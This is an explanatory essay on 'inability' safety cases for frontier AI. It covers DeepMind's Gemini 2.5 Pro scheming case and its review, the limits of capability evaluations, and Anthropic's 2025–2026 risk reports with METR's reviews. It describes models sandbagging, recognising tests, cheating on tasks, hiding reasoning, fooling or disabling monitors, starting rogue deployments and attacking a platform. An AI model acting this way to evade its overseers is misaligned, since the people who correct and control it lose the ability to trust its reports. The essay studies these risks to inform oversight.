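# Relying on AI weakness as a safety control: what oversight is lost if AI becomes competent quickly

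## How do developers argue that a model is safe because it cannot do harm?

Reliance on weakness is the state of an arrangement that is safe only while an AI system cannot do a certain thing. For example, a company might leave a bank password in a folder that its AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools) can open, and come to no harm because the agent is too clumsy to find the password and use it. A more capable agent could end that protection even if the company changed nothing else.

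Developers rely on weakness openly when they argue that a model is safe because it cannot do harm. They can set out this reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and it later spread to aviation, railways and offshore engineering. Much of the vocabulary now used for AI comes from *Safety Cases*, by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024). They sorted the possible arguments into four kinds and explained them by asking how anyone could establish that a robber will not steal a diamond.

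Developers can argue that an AI system is safe in several ways. An inability argument holds that the system could not cause the harm in any setting where it might realistically end up. A control argument holds that the system might manage the harm if left alone, but that monitoring and restrictions stop it. A trustworthiness argument holds that the system could cause the harm but does not. A deference argument relies on the word of a credible AI adviser, which might one day vouch for another AI system.

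Inability is the only one of the four arguments that rests entirely on the model's weakness. It has to hold even if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and removes every restriction, so no safeguard can count in its favour. Nobody has to trust the model or prove that a monitor works, but the argument fails once the model becomes capable enough to do harm. Clymer and colleagues rated inability arguments strong on practicality and on the confidence they can give, but weak on scalability, because they thought a system able to automate half of a large economy's cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. They expected developers to rely on inability first, then control, then trustworthiness, and eventually deference.

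Like an inability argument, a control argument claims that the model cannot do something, in this case evade its restrictions. A developer who moves from inability to control might replace the claim that the model cannot build a weapon with the claim that it cannot get past the monitor. This is usually an improvement, but the new claim needs the same kind of evidence.

### From a risk threshold to a test score

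*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest worked example of an inability argument, setting out every step of the reasoning for the risk of cyberattacks. It came from the UK AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

The top-level claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template's designers expressed this threshold in words because they thought that nobody could yet evaluate a numerical one reliably, and that tying test scores to a number would suggest a rigour that did not exist.

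The next level down consists of risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technically minded non-expert uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model cannot raise this person to the next tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice". They need to test only the easiest dangerous scenarios, on the reasoning that a model unable to help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

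Testing a model on real infrastructure would be reckless, so evaluators use proxy tasks, which are safe substitutes for the dangerous activity. Here they are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. A computer can mark the exercises by checking whether the solver found the string. To set the pass mark, evaluators estimate, ideally by experiment, how non-experts and apprentices score using only internet search. They then run the model, either as an agent working through the exercises or as an assistant to human participants.

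If the model scores below the apprentice on the exercises, developers conclude that it cannot find or exploit vulnerabilities well enough to help a non-expert, and so this risk model is of no concern. They reason the same way about the other risk models. Each step in the argument needs its own assumption, for instance that the exercises resemble real attacks, or that the evaluators did not pick tasks they knew the model was bad at. *Declare and Justify* (2024) identified the same unstated premise in developers' safety plans generally: if evaluators cannot get a model to do well on proxy tasks, it is probably not dangerous and is safe to deploy.

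One branch of the template relies on safeguards as well as inability. Nobody can test for attacks that no one has thought of yet, so the developer promises to monitor use after release and to take the model offline if something serious appears. Goemans and colleagues noted that these safeguards could fail because harm might occur before monitoring catches it, or because the developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. If the weights are public, withdrawal is not really possible.

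The AI Security Institute's summary of its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* describes inability as the implicit argument behind any use of capability evaluations (tests of what a model can do) to show that a system is safe. It also warns that confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach the threshold. Slightly unrealistic exercises or a slightly misplaced pass mark matter little when a model scores far below the threshold, but either could reverse the conclusion when the score is close. Clymer and colleagues proposed a margin of safety, which developers can measure by testing easier versions of the dangerous task and seeing which ones the model can complete. A pass-or-fail result doesn't record this margin, because a model that misses the mark by one point and a model that solves nothing are both labelled "unable". Goemans and colleagues acknowledged that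 the template's claims are binary in this way.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro case and its reviewers

Google DeepMind published an inability case on a harder subject, scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. The case covered the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. In April 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, who had no role in writing the case, published a critique of it, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They examined it as a safety engineer would examine a safety case for a railway or an aircraft.

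DeepMind argues that to cause severe harm by scheming, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is roughly a working knowledge of what it is and where it is running. Tests showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked such stealth or lacked enough situational awareness, so DeepMind concludes that it cannot cause such harm.

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing the case, roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind. Each read the case alone first, to avoid groupthink. They then checked the logic, traced ways the model could do damage, weighed the evidence and wrote counter-arguments. For each piece of evidence, they asked whether it was more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They answered in words because probabilities would have been too subjective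 to publish.

The reviewers praised much of DeepMind's case. Its top-level claim was clear and avoided the harder problem of proving that the model was aligned. The evaluations were thoughtful, and DeepMind had released them for others to use. The case was also more open about its structure and several of its weak points than most public justifications for deploying a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time). DeepMind had already listed many of the objections that appear in the review.

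The reviewers nonetheless found only moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show expert human stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed. They found weak support for the more important claim, that it lacks the stealth relevant to deployment. They reached the same verdict on situational awareness. Nine of the eleven awareness tests were variations on one problem, in which the model has to notice that it cannot finish a task without editing a configuration file, so the reviewers estimated that the eleven were worth about three distinct tests. They thought two of the five stealth tests provided meaningful evidence: one on covering tracks and one on wording forbidden content so that an automated monitor misses it. A test of swaying human decisions gave mild evidence of stealth, since models succeeded undetected 35 to 56% of the time.

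The reviewers also challenged the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, citing two counterexamples. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it deployed faulty code that sent over four million orders into the market in 45 minutes. In both cases, nobody hid the change, but it went through a privileged channel and the ordinary checks missed it.

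Both examples were accidents, so they are weak evidence of how a schemer would fare, and Knight Capital's loss falls short of the billion-dollar threshold that the reviewers adopted for severe harm. But DeepMind's argument included the claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the CrowdStrike example alone puts that claim in serious doubt.

That claim was also the least supported part of the case. In its diagram, DeepMind labelled the evidence for it "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found neither, only a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled saboteurs. They objected that AI systems act faster than employees, produce more work than people can check, and may repeat the same fault across many copies, while human reviewers get tired and come to trust the machine. In a follow-up that August,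 *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) concluded that the "inability" case was arguably a control case, because it assumed working oversight. Customers who buy the model do not get DeepMind's oversight with it.

This seems to me the most useful result of the exercise for spotting reliance on weakness. The model's lack of stealth counted as protection only because someone was supposed to be watching, and that monitoring counted as adequate only because the model lacked stealth. The model could become stealthier, or the monitoring could weaken, without anyone revisiting the other safeguard.

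The reviewers added that the case could weaken over time. Situational awareness, planning and an understanding of other minds all make a model more useful, so developers are trying to build the very abilities that a model must lack for the case to hold. DeepMind limited the case to immediate successors within four months, but did not tie that limit to anything measurable.

The reviewers found that the published evidence was not enough to rule out successful scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they did not show that the model was capable of it. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard of a deployment decision.

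### Why absence is hard to prove

An argument that a model is safe because it cannot do harm needs an upper bound on what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish a lower bound but not an upper bound. One success proves that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that it failed on that attempt, with that prompt and those tools.

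Part of the difficulty is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Goemans and colleagues wanted evaluators to try many prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, and fine-tune it (train it further) on worked examples of the task, stopping only when more effort brought little improvement. Even then, an attacker may get better results. For example, a state could train the model on its own private collection of software vulnerabilities. Evaluators are also short of time. Some told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they now got days with a new model instead of weeks, often through a single connection with capped use that they shared with other testers.

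A model can also gain abilities after it is tested. Users wrap models in scaffolding, software that lets a model plan, call tools and keep notes, and better scaffolding can make an unchanged model much more capable. The DeepMind reviewers outlined a plausible internal deployment with eleven components, including memory, tool access and prompt assembly. DeepMind's tests covered one of them, the language model. Memory and prompts can give a model knowledge of its surroundings that it failed to work out alone in a test.

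A model may also sandbag, which means deliberately performing below its ability on a test or task. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) separates sandbagging that researchers induce, for example by training a model to reveal a skill only after a password, from sandbagging that emerges from what the model itself has learned. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought frontier models were very unlikely to be capable of the emergent kind. In July 2026, Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the nonprofit evaluator METR, told Axios that models were learning to recognize when they were being evaluated. Sandbagging on a test requires both recognizing the test and withholding ability.

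The main check for whether a model is hiding a skill is to fine-tune it on correct demonstrations, which should bring the skill out. But as Clymer and colleagues pointed out, the training can fail for mundane reasons, such as too few examples or examples that show a method unsuited to the model, and a sufficiently advanced system might resist it. Another check comes from neuropsychologists, who have long used it to catch patients faking memory loss. On a four-option test, someone who knows nothing scores about 25%, so someone who scores well below that must know the right answers in order to avoid them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models told to underperform. The models favoured particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, so the expected below-chance scores did not appear.

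Sandbagging makes the reasoning in a safety case like DeepMind's circular. A model with even modest awareness of its situation would have the means, and possibly a motive, to fail a test of situational awareness, so the test result is trustworthy only if the model lacks the ability it tests for.

Saturation causes the opposite problem, because models score so high that the test no longer shows differences or progress. If a model gets a perfect score on a biology quiz, its developer can no longer cite the quiz as evidence that the model cannot help make a weapon, though the score does not show that it can. Replacement tests are expensive. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp builds evaluations, told Axios that clients wanted a "hard mode" cyber test based on serious unpublished vulnerabilities. A single vulnerability of this kind can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the other bidders include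 the Russian and North Korean governments.

### What a run of failures shows

Suppose none of this applies: the elicitation is perfect, the model is trying, and the test is hard enough. There is still a statistical limit. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that the data leave open at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve:

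*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

A model with a true success rate of about 5.8% would still fail all 50 attempts in a test one time in twenty. An attacker who could try the same task 20 times with that model would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest true success rate still allowed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
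| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The bound shrinks roughly as 3/*n*, so making it ten times smaller takes ten times as many trials. The DeepMind reviewers noted that systems capable of severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion trials without a failure. Published evaluations often fall short of much less strict standards. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied tests of this kind to existing results and found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities had too few trials for the thresholds their policy claims implied.

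Kaur (2026) showed in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that clean results can be strong evidence when the harm in question would be common. The paper compared a model with a 1% harm rate to one with half that rate. On a 520-prompt test, a clean result provided about 1.4 times as much evidence as one observed harm. At a rate of one in 100,000, one observed harm provided about 266 times as much evidence as a clean result.

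Better elicitation also provides more evidence than extra trials do. Suppose a procedure draws out the behaviour 90% of the time from a dangerous model and 10% of the time from a safe one. Kaur calculates that one attempt that fails to elicit the behaviour is then as strong evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 clean prompts on a passive test for a one-in-a-thousand harm.

The formula depends on the attempts being independent. If a model is sandbagging, its fifty failures all come from a single decision to fail, so five hundred more attempts would add almost no evidence.

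### The forecast

In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* called the prevailing practice "safety-through-incompetence". Chan, then at METR, said AI companies were implicitly relying on low benchmark scores to justify their releases. Those scores were already rising. Models reached human level on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions written to be hard for AI, within a year of its release in 2023. On one part of LAB-Bench, a biology test released in July 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% by that September, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access.

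Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". He meant that developers could no longer truthfully say that their models were unable to do the dangerous things, and would have to argue from their safeguards instead, not that models would start causing catastrophes within the year. Redwood was developing tests for control arguments, so he knew the subject well but also had a stake in the alternative. Chan thought the field was "not at all" ready for this change, because the tests for whether safeguards worked were rudimentary and followed no common standard.

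## What happened to these arguments as models improved in 2025 and 2026?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its safety argument four times in ten months, each time for a more capable model. The first was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025). The February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) came next, then its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) in April and the August edition of the *Risk Report* (2026).

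All four deal with the danger that a model with wide access inside an important organisation might tamper with its systems or decisions, and so make a later catastrophe more likely. For example, the model might alter the results of safety research.

| Published | Model analysed | What Anthropic argued the model could not do | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Work reliably on long, complex tasks, or reliably hide its reasoning during them | Very low, but not completely negligible |
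| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Hide dangerous goals from testers, or do much complex reasoning and planning out of sight | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence about it | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an internal "Model 2" | Undermine oversight unnoticed (judged unlikely) | Low |

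### Opus 4 and the value of a clumsy model

Anthropic (2025) based the Opus 4 case on three claims, two of which describe weaknesses. The model was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work. It also could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when testers told it to. Finally, Anthropic thought the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

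The evidence that Opus 4 was unreliable consisted of mundane errors. It made occasional but recurring mistakes in two- and three-digit arithmetic, called functions that did not exist in common programming libraries, and tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up. Anthropic doubted that such a model could carry out a plan with many steps, especially if each step also had to look innocent.

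Unreliability also made sabotage easier to detect. Anthropic expected that if Opus 4 attempted sabotage at this level of difficulty, it would fail visibly, and often enough for staff to notice and add safeguards. A single improvement in the model's competence would weaken both protections, because sabotage would succeed more often and give staff less warning.

Anthropic acknowledged this dependence, writing that the model's limits made its "relatively simple safeguards and alignment assessments effective" (an alignment assessment tests whether a model has harmful aims). It based its conclusion on four things: the model's limited capabilities, its apparent lack of dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and monitoring and security that Anthropic called incomplete. It warned that weakening any one of these could substantially raise the risk.

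Three tests supported the claim about hiding. In SHADE-Arena, a model receives an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and has to complete the side task without getting caught. When Opus 4 wrote out its reasoning first, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. A second test asked it to do machine learning research badly on purpose, and the results were usually either obvious sabotage or good work. In the third, Opus 4 had to commit a blatant act of sabotage rarely enough that spot checks might miss it. It did very badly, except when monitored and unmonitored cases looked obviously different. Anthropic was not highly confident that any of the three tests had drawn out the model's full ability.

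Anthropic thought it very unlikely that Opus 4 was sandbagging, partly because its unreliability greatly reduced how widely the company used it and how much access it got, so faking unreliability would have been self-defeating. This points to another form of reliance on weakness, since some limits on Opus 4's access existed because the model was not good enough to use more widely. A reliable successor would get more access without anyone deciding to relax a safeguard.

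Anthropic did not expect the argument to last. It predicted that models might be able to deliberately subvert many of its assessments and safeguards in the relatively near future, which could require a substantial redesign. It had already excluded two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, from the pilot's conclusions. Both had shown warning signs by recognising when they were being tested.

### Why written reasoning gives overseers something to read

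A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and does a limited amount of computation for each. That is enough for many simple questions, but often not for a problem with a long chain of steps that each need the result of the last. For such a problem, the model writes down intermediate results and reads them back as it continues, as a person does when multiplying two five-digit numbers on paper.

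If a model needs to write in order to plan complicated sabotage, a person or another AI system acting as a monitor can read the plan.

This protection comes from something the model cannot do, and doesn't require the model to be honest. Anthropic expected Opus 4 to reason overtly on many complex sabotage tasks, but did not expect it to reveal everything that went into its reasoning. A model can leave out a motive it doesn't need to work through in writing. Written reasoning therefore protects better against long schemes than against a single, unplanned harmful act. The pilot gave less reassurance about one-off actions for similar reasons.

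METR's progress report for June 2026 describes a test in which one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, playing the part of a misbehaving model (METR, 2026). The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool monitors.

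Unlike the researcher, the models of the time mostly could not plan in private. If Anthropic left its monitors unchanged, a model that gained this ability would face monitors that a person had beaten with modest effort.

If models could reason without writing it down, monitors would have only actions to judge, and a line of code that opens a security hole looks the same whether the model wrote it by mistake or by design. Investigators would lose much of the record of why a model did something. Tests would also be harder to trust. For example, Anthropic's case that Opus 4 was not faking its sabotage results relied on reading its reasoning. To fool those tests, the model would have had to recognise them and decide to deceive without writing any of this down.

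The difficulty could disappear without anyone intending it. A stronger model may do more work per token. Developers could also build models that pass internal numerical states from step to step instead of text. Written reasoning takes time and costs money, so developers have a commercial reason to reduce it.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative while the model still depends on it. Anthropic acknowledged that it had trained Opus 4 in a way that probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. It said it had moved away from this in newer models, but the problem persisted. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the August report, lists the exposure of written reasoning to grading pressure among the problems Anthropic disclosed there.

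### February and April: the weakness shrinks

By February 2026, Anthropic was describing a much more able model, Opus 4.6, as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. Anthropic still relied on the model's limits, but its claims about them were narrower. It judged Opus 4.6 very unlikely to be capable of hiding dangerous, consistent goals from the alignment assessment. It also argued that limits on the model's opaque reasoning (reasoning that does not appear in its text) and long-term planning made ambitious harm very difficult while monitoring and security were in place.

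One of these weaknesses was already shrinking. When testers told Opus 4.6 to complete suspicious side tasks during normal work without attracting attention, the model did significantly better than earlier models. Anthropic called the result concerning but did not think it significantly undermined its other conclusions.

The February report also explains why greater ability and weaker oversight tend to come together. Anthropic considered serious sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably complete complex technical tasks and people were heavily involved in reviewing their work. It considered sabotage highly plausible if models routinely did technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do. It predicted that models as capable as its own research scientists would probably work this way. People review a weak model's work closely because it needs correcting, and this reason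 for review weakens as the model improves.

Another supporting argument was that Opus 4.6 probably lacked dangerous goals because it resembled earlier Claude models, which had been widely used without showing signs of such goals. Anthropic warned that this reasoning works only when the earlier model is not dramatically less capable than the new one.

Two months later, that condition was harder to meet for Mythos Preview, because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than between previous releases. Anthropic therefore gave the continuity argument less weight. It also lost confidence in an earlier reassuring experiment, in which researchers had deliberately tried to train misaligned models and found that small changes to the normal training process did not readily produce a subtle schemer. That experiment had used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which were much less capable than Mythos Preview.

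Mythos Preview could do many tasks that would take a specialist hours or days. It also had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions Anthropic was considering, so the company could not rule them out based on limited access alone. The February report had a separate heading for limited ability on long software tasks. In April, Anthropic organised the evidence on relevant capabilities under opaque reasoning, secret keeping, and careful and decisive action.

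The April argument has two parts: the model is unlikely to attempt serious harm, and monitoring and security would probably stop an attempt. Anthropic supported both with tests of covert capabilities. If the model could act covertly, testers might miss its bad intentions and monitors might miss its bad actions, so the two parts are less independent than they look.

Anthropic also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think they posed significant safety risks "for a model at this capability level", but said the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. Anthropic was therefore relying on Mythos Preview's limited capability to keep the company's own mistakes from becoming dangerous.

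In June, Anthropic (2026) still rated the alignment risk "very low" in its system card (the document that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It corrected the executive summary, which had mistakenly said "low". The official rating changed to "low" seven weeks later.

### The August claim that supports the others

The August report covers the period up to July 15, 2026. Anthropic staff already made heavy use of Model 2, the most capable model in the report, and the company did not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

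Claim 1 in the report is that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to secretly undermine the oversight their developer relies on. As evidence, Mowshowitz describes tests in which models did poorly at reasoning opaquely, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and acting selectively. He thought the claim was probably true for now, but pointed out that a model with strong covert capabilities might also recognise the tests.

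Anthropic divides misalignment into a known kind, an unknown kind that appears across many situations, and an unknown kind that appears only in particular contexts. For each, it multiplies three quantities:

risk = chance that the misalignment occurs × harm if it does × share of that harm which safeguards fail to prevent

Several later claims in the report argue that one of these quantities is low, and they need Claim 1 in order to do so:

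- Anthropic expects little harm from known misalignment. This assumes that the bad behaviour it has seen is not a sign of something worse that models are hiding.
- It considers severe, widespread misalignment very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. This assumes that earlier models and the alignment assessment would have shown signs of it.
- It makes a similar argument about misalignment in particular contexts, with less confidence.
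- It expects safeguards to prevent most catastrophic harm, because a model would probably have to try repeatedly and monitors would catch at least one attempt. This assumes that the model cannot disguise its attempts.

Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. It also claimed that safeguards were "somewhat likely" to limit the harm even from widespread, undetected misalignment. Mowshowitz disagreed, because the model would already have got past the people and systems meant to detect the misalignment.

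Some made-up numbers show how much depends on Claim 1. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerously misaligned, and that overseers would spot a misaligned model 95% of the time and never raise a false alarm. They see nothing wrong. The chance that the model is misaligned is now

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90) ≈ 0.6%

Now suppose the model is good at hiding, so that overseers would spot it only 10% of the time. They again see nothing wrong, but the chance is now

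(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90) ≈ 9%

The overseers have learned almost nothing from the clean record. If monitors also catch harmful actions at these rates, the share of harm that gets through rises from 5% to 90%. Together, the two changes make the estimated risk about 300 times higher, even though the overseers have seen the same record in both cases.

Anthropic listed several limitations of its case, including that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed and that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". The misalignment assessment covers only present models, including ways they might corrupt future ones, so Anthropic was not claiming that the weakness would last. It publishes these reports every three to six months, and a sudden change could happen between two of them.

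Axios reported that Anthropic attributed the higher rating to recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz, the claims taken at face value pointed to "very low" risk, but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become more uncertain. Anthropic still considered strong covert capabilities unlikely, so the change reflected reduced trust in the argument.

The incidents, which included an attack by OpenAI models on the AI platform Hugging Face, showed that even a model that is bad at hiding its actions can go unnoticed when nobody is looking in the right place. Claim 1 does not address this. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic had overlooked unintended internet access in one of its evaluations, and three cases in which models hacked real websites, until events at OpenAI prompted a review.

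METR reviewed this part of the August report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Reviewers working this way can check Anthropic's reasoning, but they cannot establish whether the tests behind Claim 1 revealed everything the models could do. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during publication.

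### What agents could do inside four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report covers February 16 to March 16, 2026, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR examined whether the companies' AI agents could start a rogue deployment, meaning copies of a model running without permission or proper oversight. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them robust.

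These figures come from URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a third-party summary. METR examined 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour. The agents succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a skilled human more than two days of work, a time horizon that METR's tests could no longer measure well. About 16% of their successes on hard tasks involved cheating. On a test of subverting oversight, they scored about 72%, compared with about 90% for human experts.

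The reassuring part of METR's conclusion is that the agents could not keep a rogue deployment going against people trying to shut it down. That inability protected the companies, but the margin was fairly small, because the agents could already start such a deployment.

Monitors caught more than 80% of bad behaviour in artificial scenarios. If each attempt has a 20% chance of escaping notice, and the attempts are independent, the chance that three in a row escape is 0.2³, or 0.8%. This supports Anthropic's expectation that monitors would catch a model that tried repeatedly. But a model that could succeed on its first attempt would escape notice one time in five, or more often if it chose a time when monitoring was weak.

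### The claim that models cannot replace researchers

Anthropic made a separate inability argument about AI research. Models that can do AI researchers' work might speed up AI progress so much that companies and governments could not keep up with the risks. In February 2026, Anthropic rated this risk "very low" because it thought Opus 4.6 was far from being able to fully automate that work.

By the time Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6, most of its tests of autonomous work were saturated, so it surveyed 16 employees instead. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

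Eleven people chose that answer. Five initially gave a different one, and Anthropic asked them to clarify. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

This was slightly inaccurate. Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five never directly answered the question, so the correct result was fifteen below 50% and one missing answer. METR treated the miscount as a significant issue in its original review, but dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

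METR had no reason to think that the follow-up conversations put strong pressure on anyone, although it saw only summaries of them. But Anthropic selectively followed up with people whose answers implied higher risk, so the procedure could only reduce the number of worrying answers. If some of the other eleven had also misunderstood the question, nobody would have found out.

METR had more serious objections to the survey. An employee who thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher would have given the same answer as one who thought there was no chance. Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the capability level it wanted to rule out, and asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see". This wording could nudge employees towards low estimates. METR also doubted that employees could answer accurately, because its own earlier trials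 had shown that people are poor at estimating how much AI affects their work.

METR also thought Anthropic was testing for the wrong thing, because AI could greatly accelerate research before it replaced researchers entirely. This could happen if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the direction.

METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but would probably have rejected that conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR relied on its own evaluations and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a field of research. Much of that evidence became available only after the release, so a developer cannot use it to decide whether to release a model.

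In its August report, Anthropic expected the problem to begin at around "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It found that this had not happened yet, but was "less confident" in the assessment. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated. Mowshowitz reported that Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic now rated the risk "low".

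A doubling in the pace of progress is easier to connect to real danger than a survey answer, but the doubling can only show up after models can already cause it. METR had recommended indicators that would give earlier warning, such as how quickly algorithms become more efficient and how much the company spends on different parts of its research.

In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. But it went further than Anthropic had, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

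METR had much better access for this review than Jurkovic and colleagues had in October, but readers can check little of what it saw. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that it could help other developers move faster. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. This may become a general problem, because evidence about a model's abilities becomes more commercially valuable as the model gets closer to doing AI research, and developers will want to publish less of it.

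### How accurate was the forecast?

Buck Shlegeris predicted in early 2025 that inability arguments would fail over the next year. The four risk categories in Anthropic's February 2026 report give mixed support for his prediction.

The prediction was right for known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.6 had extensive knowledge of biology and chemistry, and relied on safeguards such as classifiers that block dangerous requests. For new kinds of weapons, Anthropic still argued that the model was not capable enough to help. It made a similar argument about automated research, and METR accepted the conclusion but not the evidence for it. Anthropic's argument about sabotage relied on both the model's inability and safeguards.

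Shlegeris's forecast looked better a few months later, right about the direction though somewhat early on the timing. By April, Anthropic was saying that its newest model could do tasks that take specialists days. By July, METR thought AI had plausibly passed the early warning threshold for automated research.

He expected developers to base their arguments on their safeguards instead, and Anthropic partly did. But those safeguards have weaknesses. In August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. Its case for monitoring also still depends on models being bad at deceiving the monitors. Anthropic no longer claims that its models cannot do long and difficult work, and now relies on the claim that they cannot do it in secret. This is harder to test than the old claim, because failure at a long task is easy to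 see, but a model that has learned to hide its actions may look the same as one with nothing to hide.

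## How fast can a weakness disappear?

In March 2026, the best AI models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which a system has to work out for itself what to do. Members of the public could finish the games without instructions. By November, one model had scored 100%. AI's trouble with unfamiliar work is one reason people stay involved in what it does, so the speed of this change matters beyond games.

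### From 0.5% to 100% on unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs reasoning tests, describes the games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by experimenting, then apply them on later levels that combine them in harder ways. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to make each one different from the others and from existing video games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two people finished the first time they saw them.

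The foundation scores each level by dividing a strong human player's number of moves by the model's and squaring the result, so a model that takes twice as many moves as the person gets 25%. Later levels count for more in the overall score.

| Reported | Model | Standard setup | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
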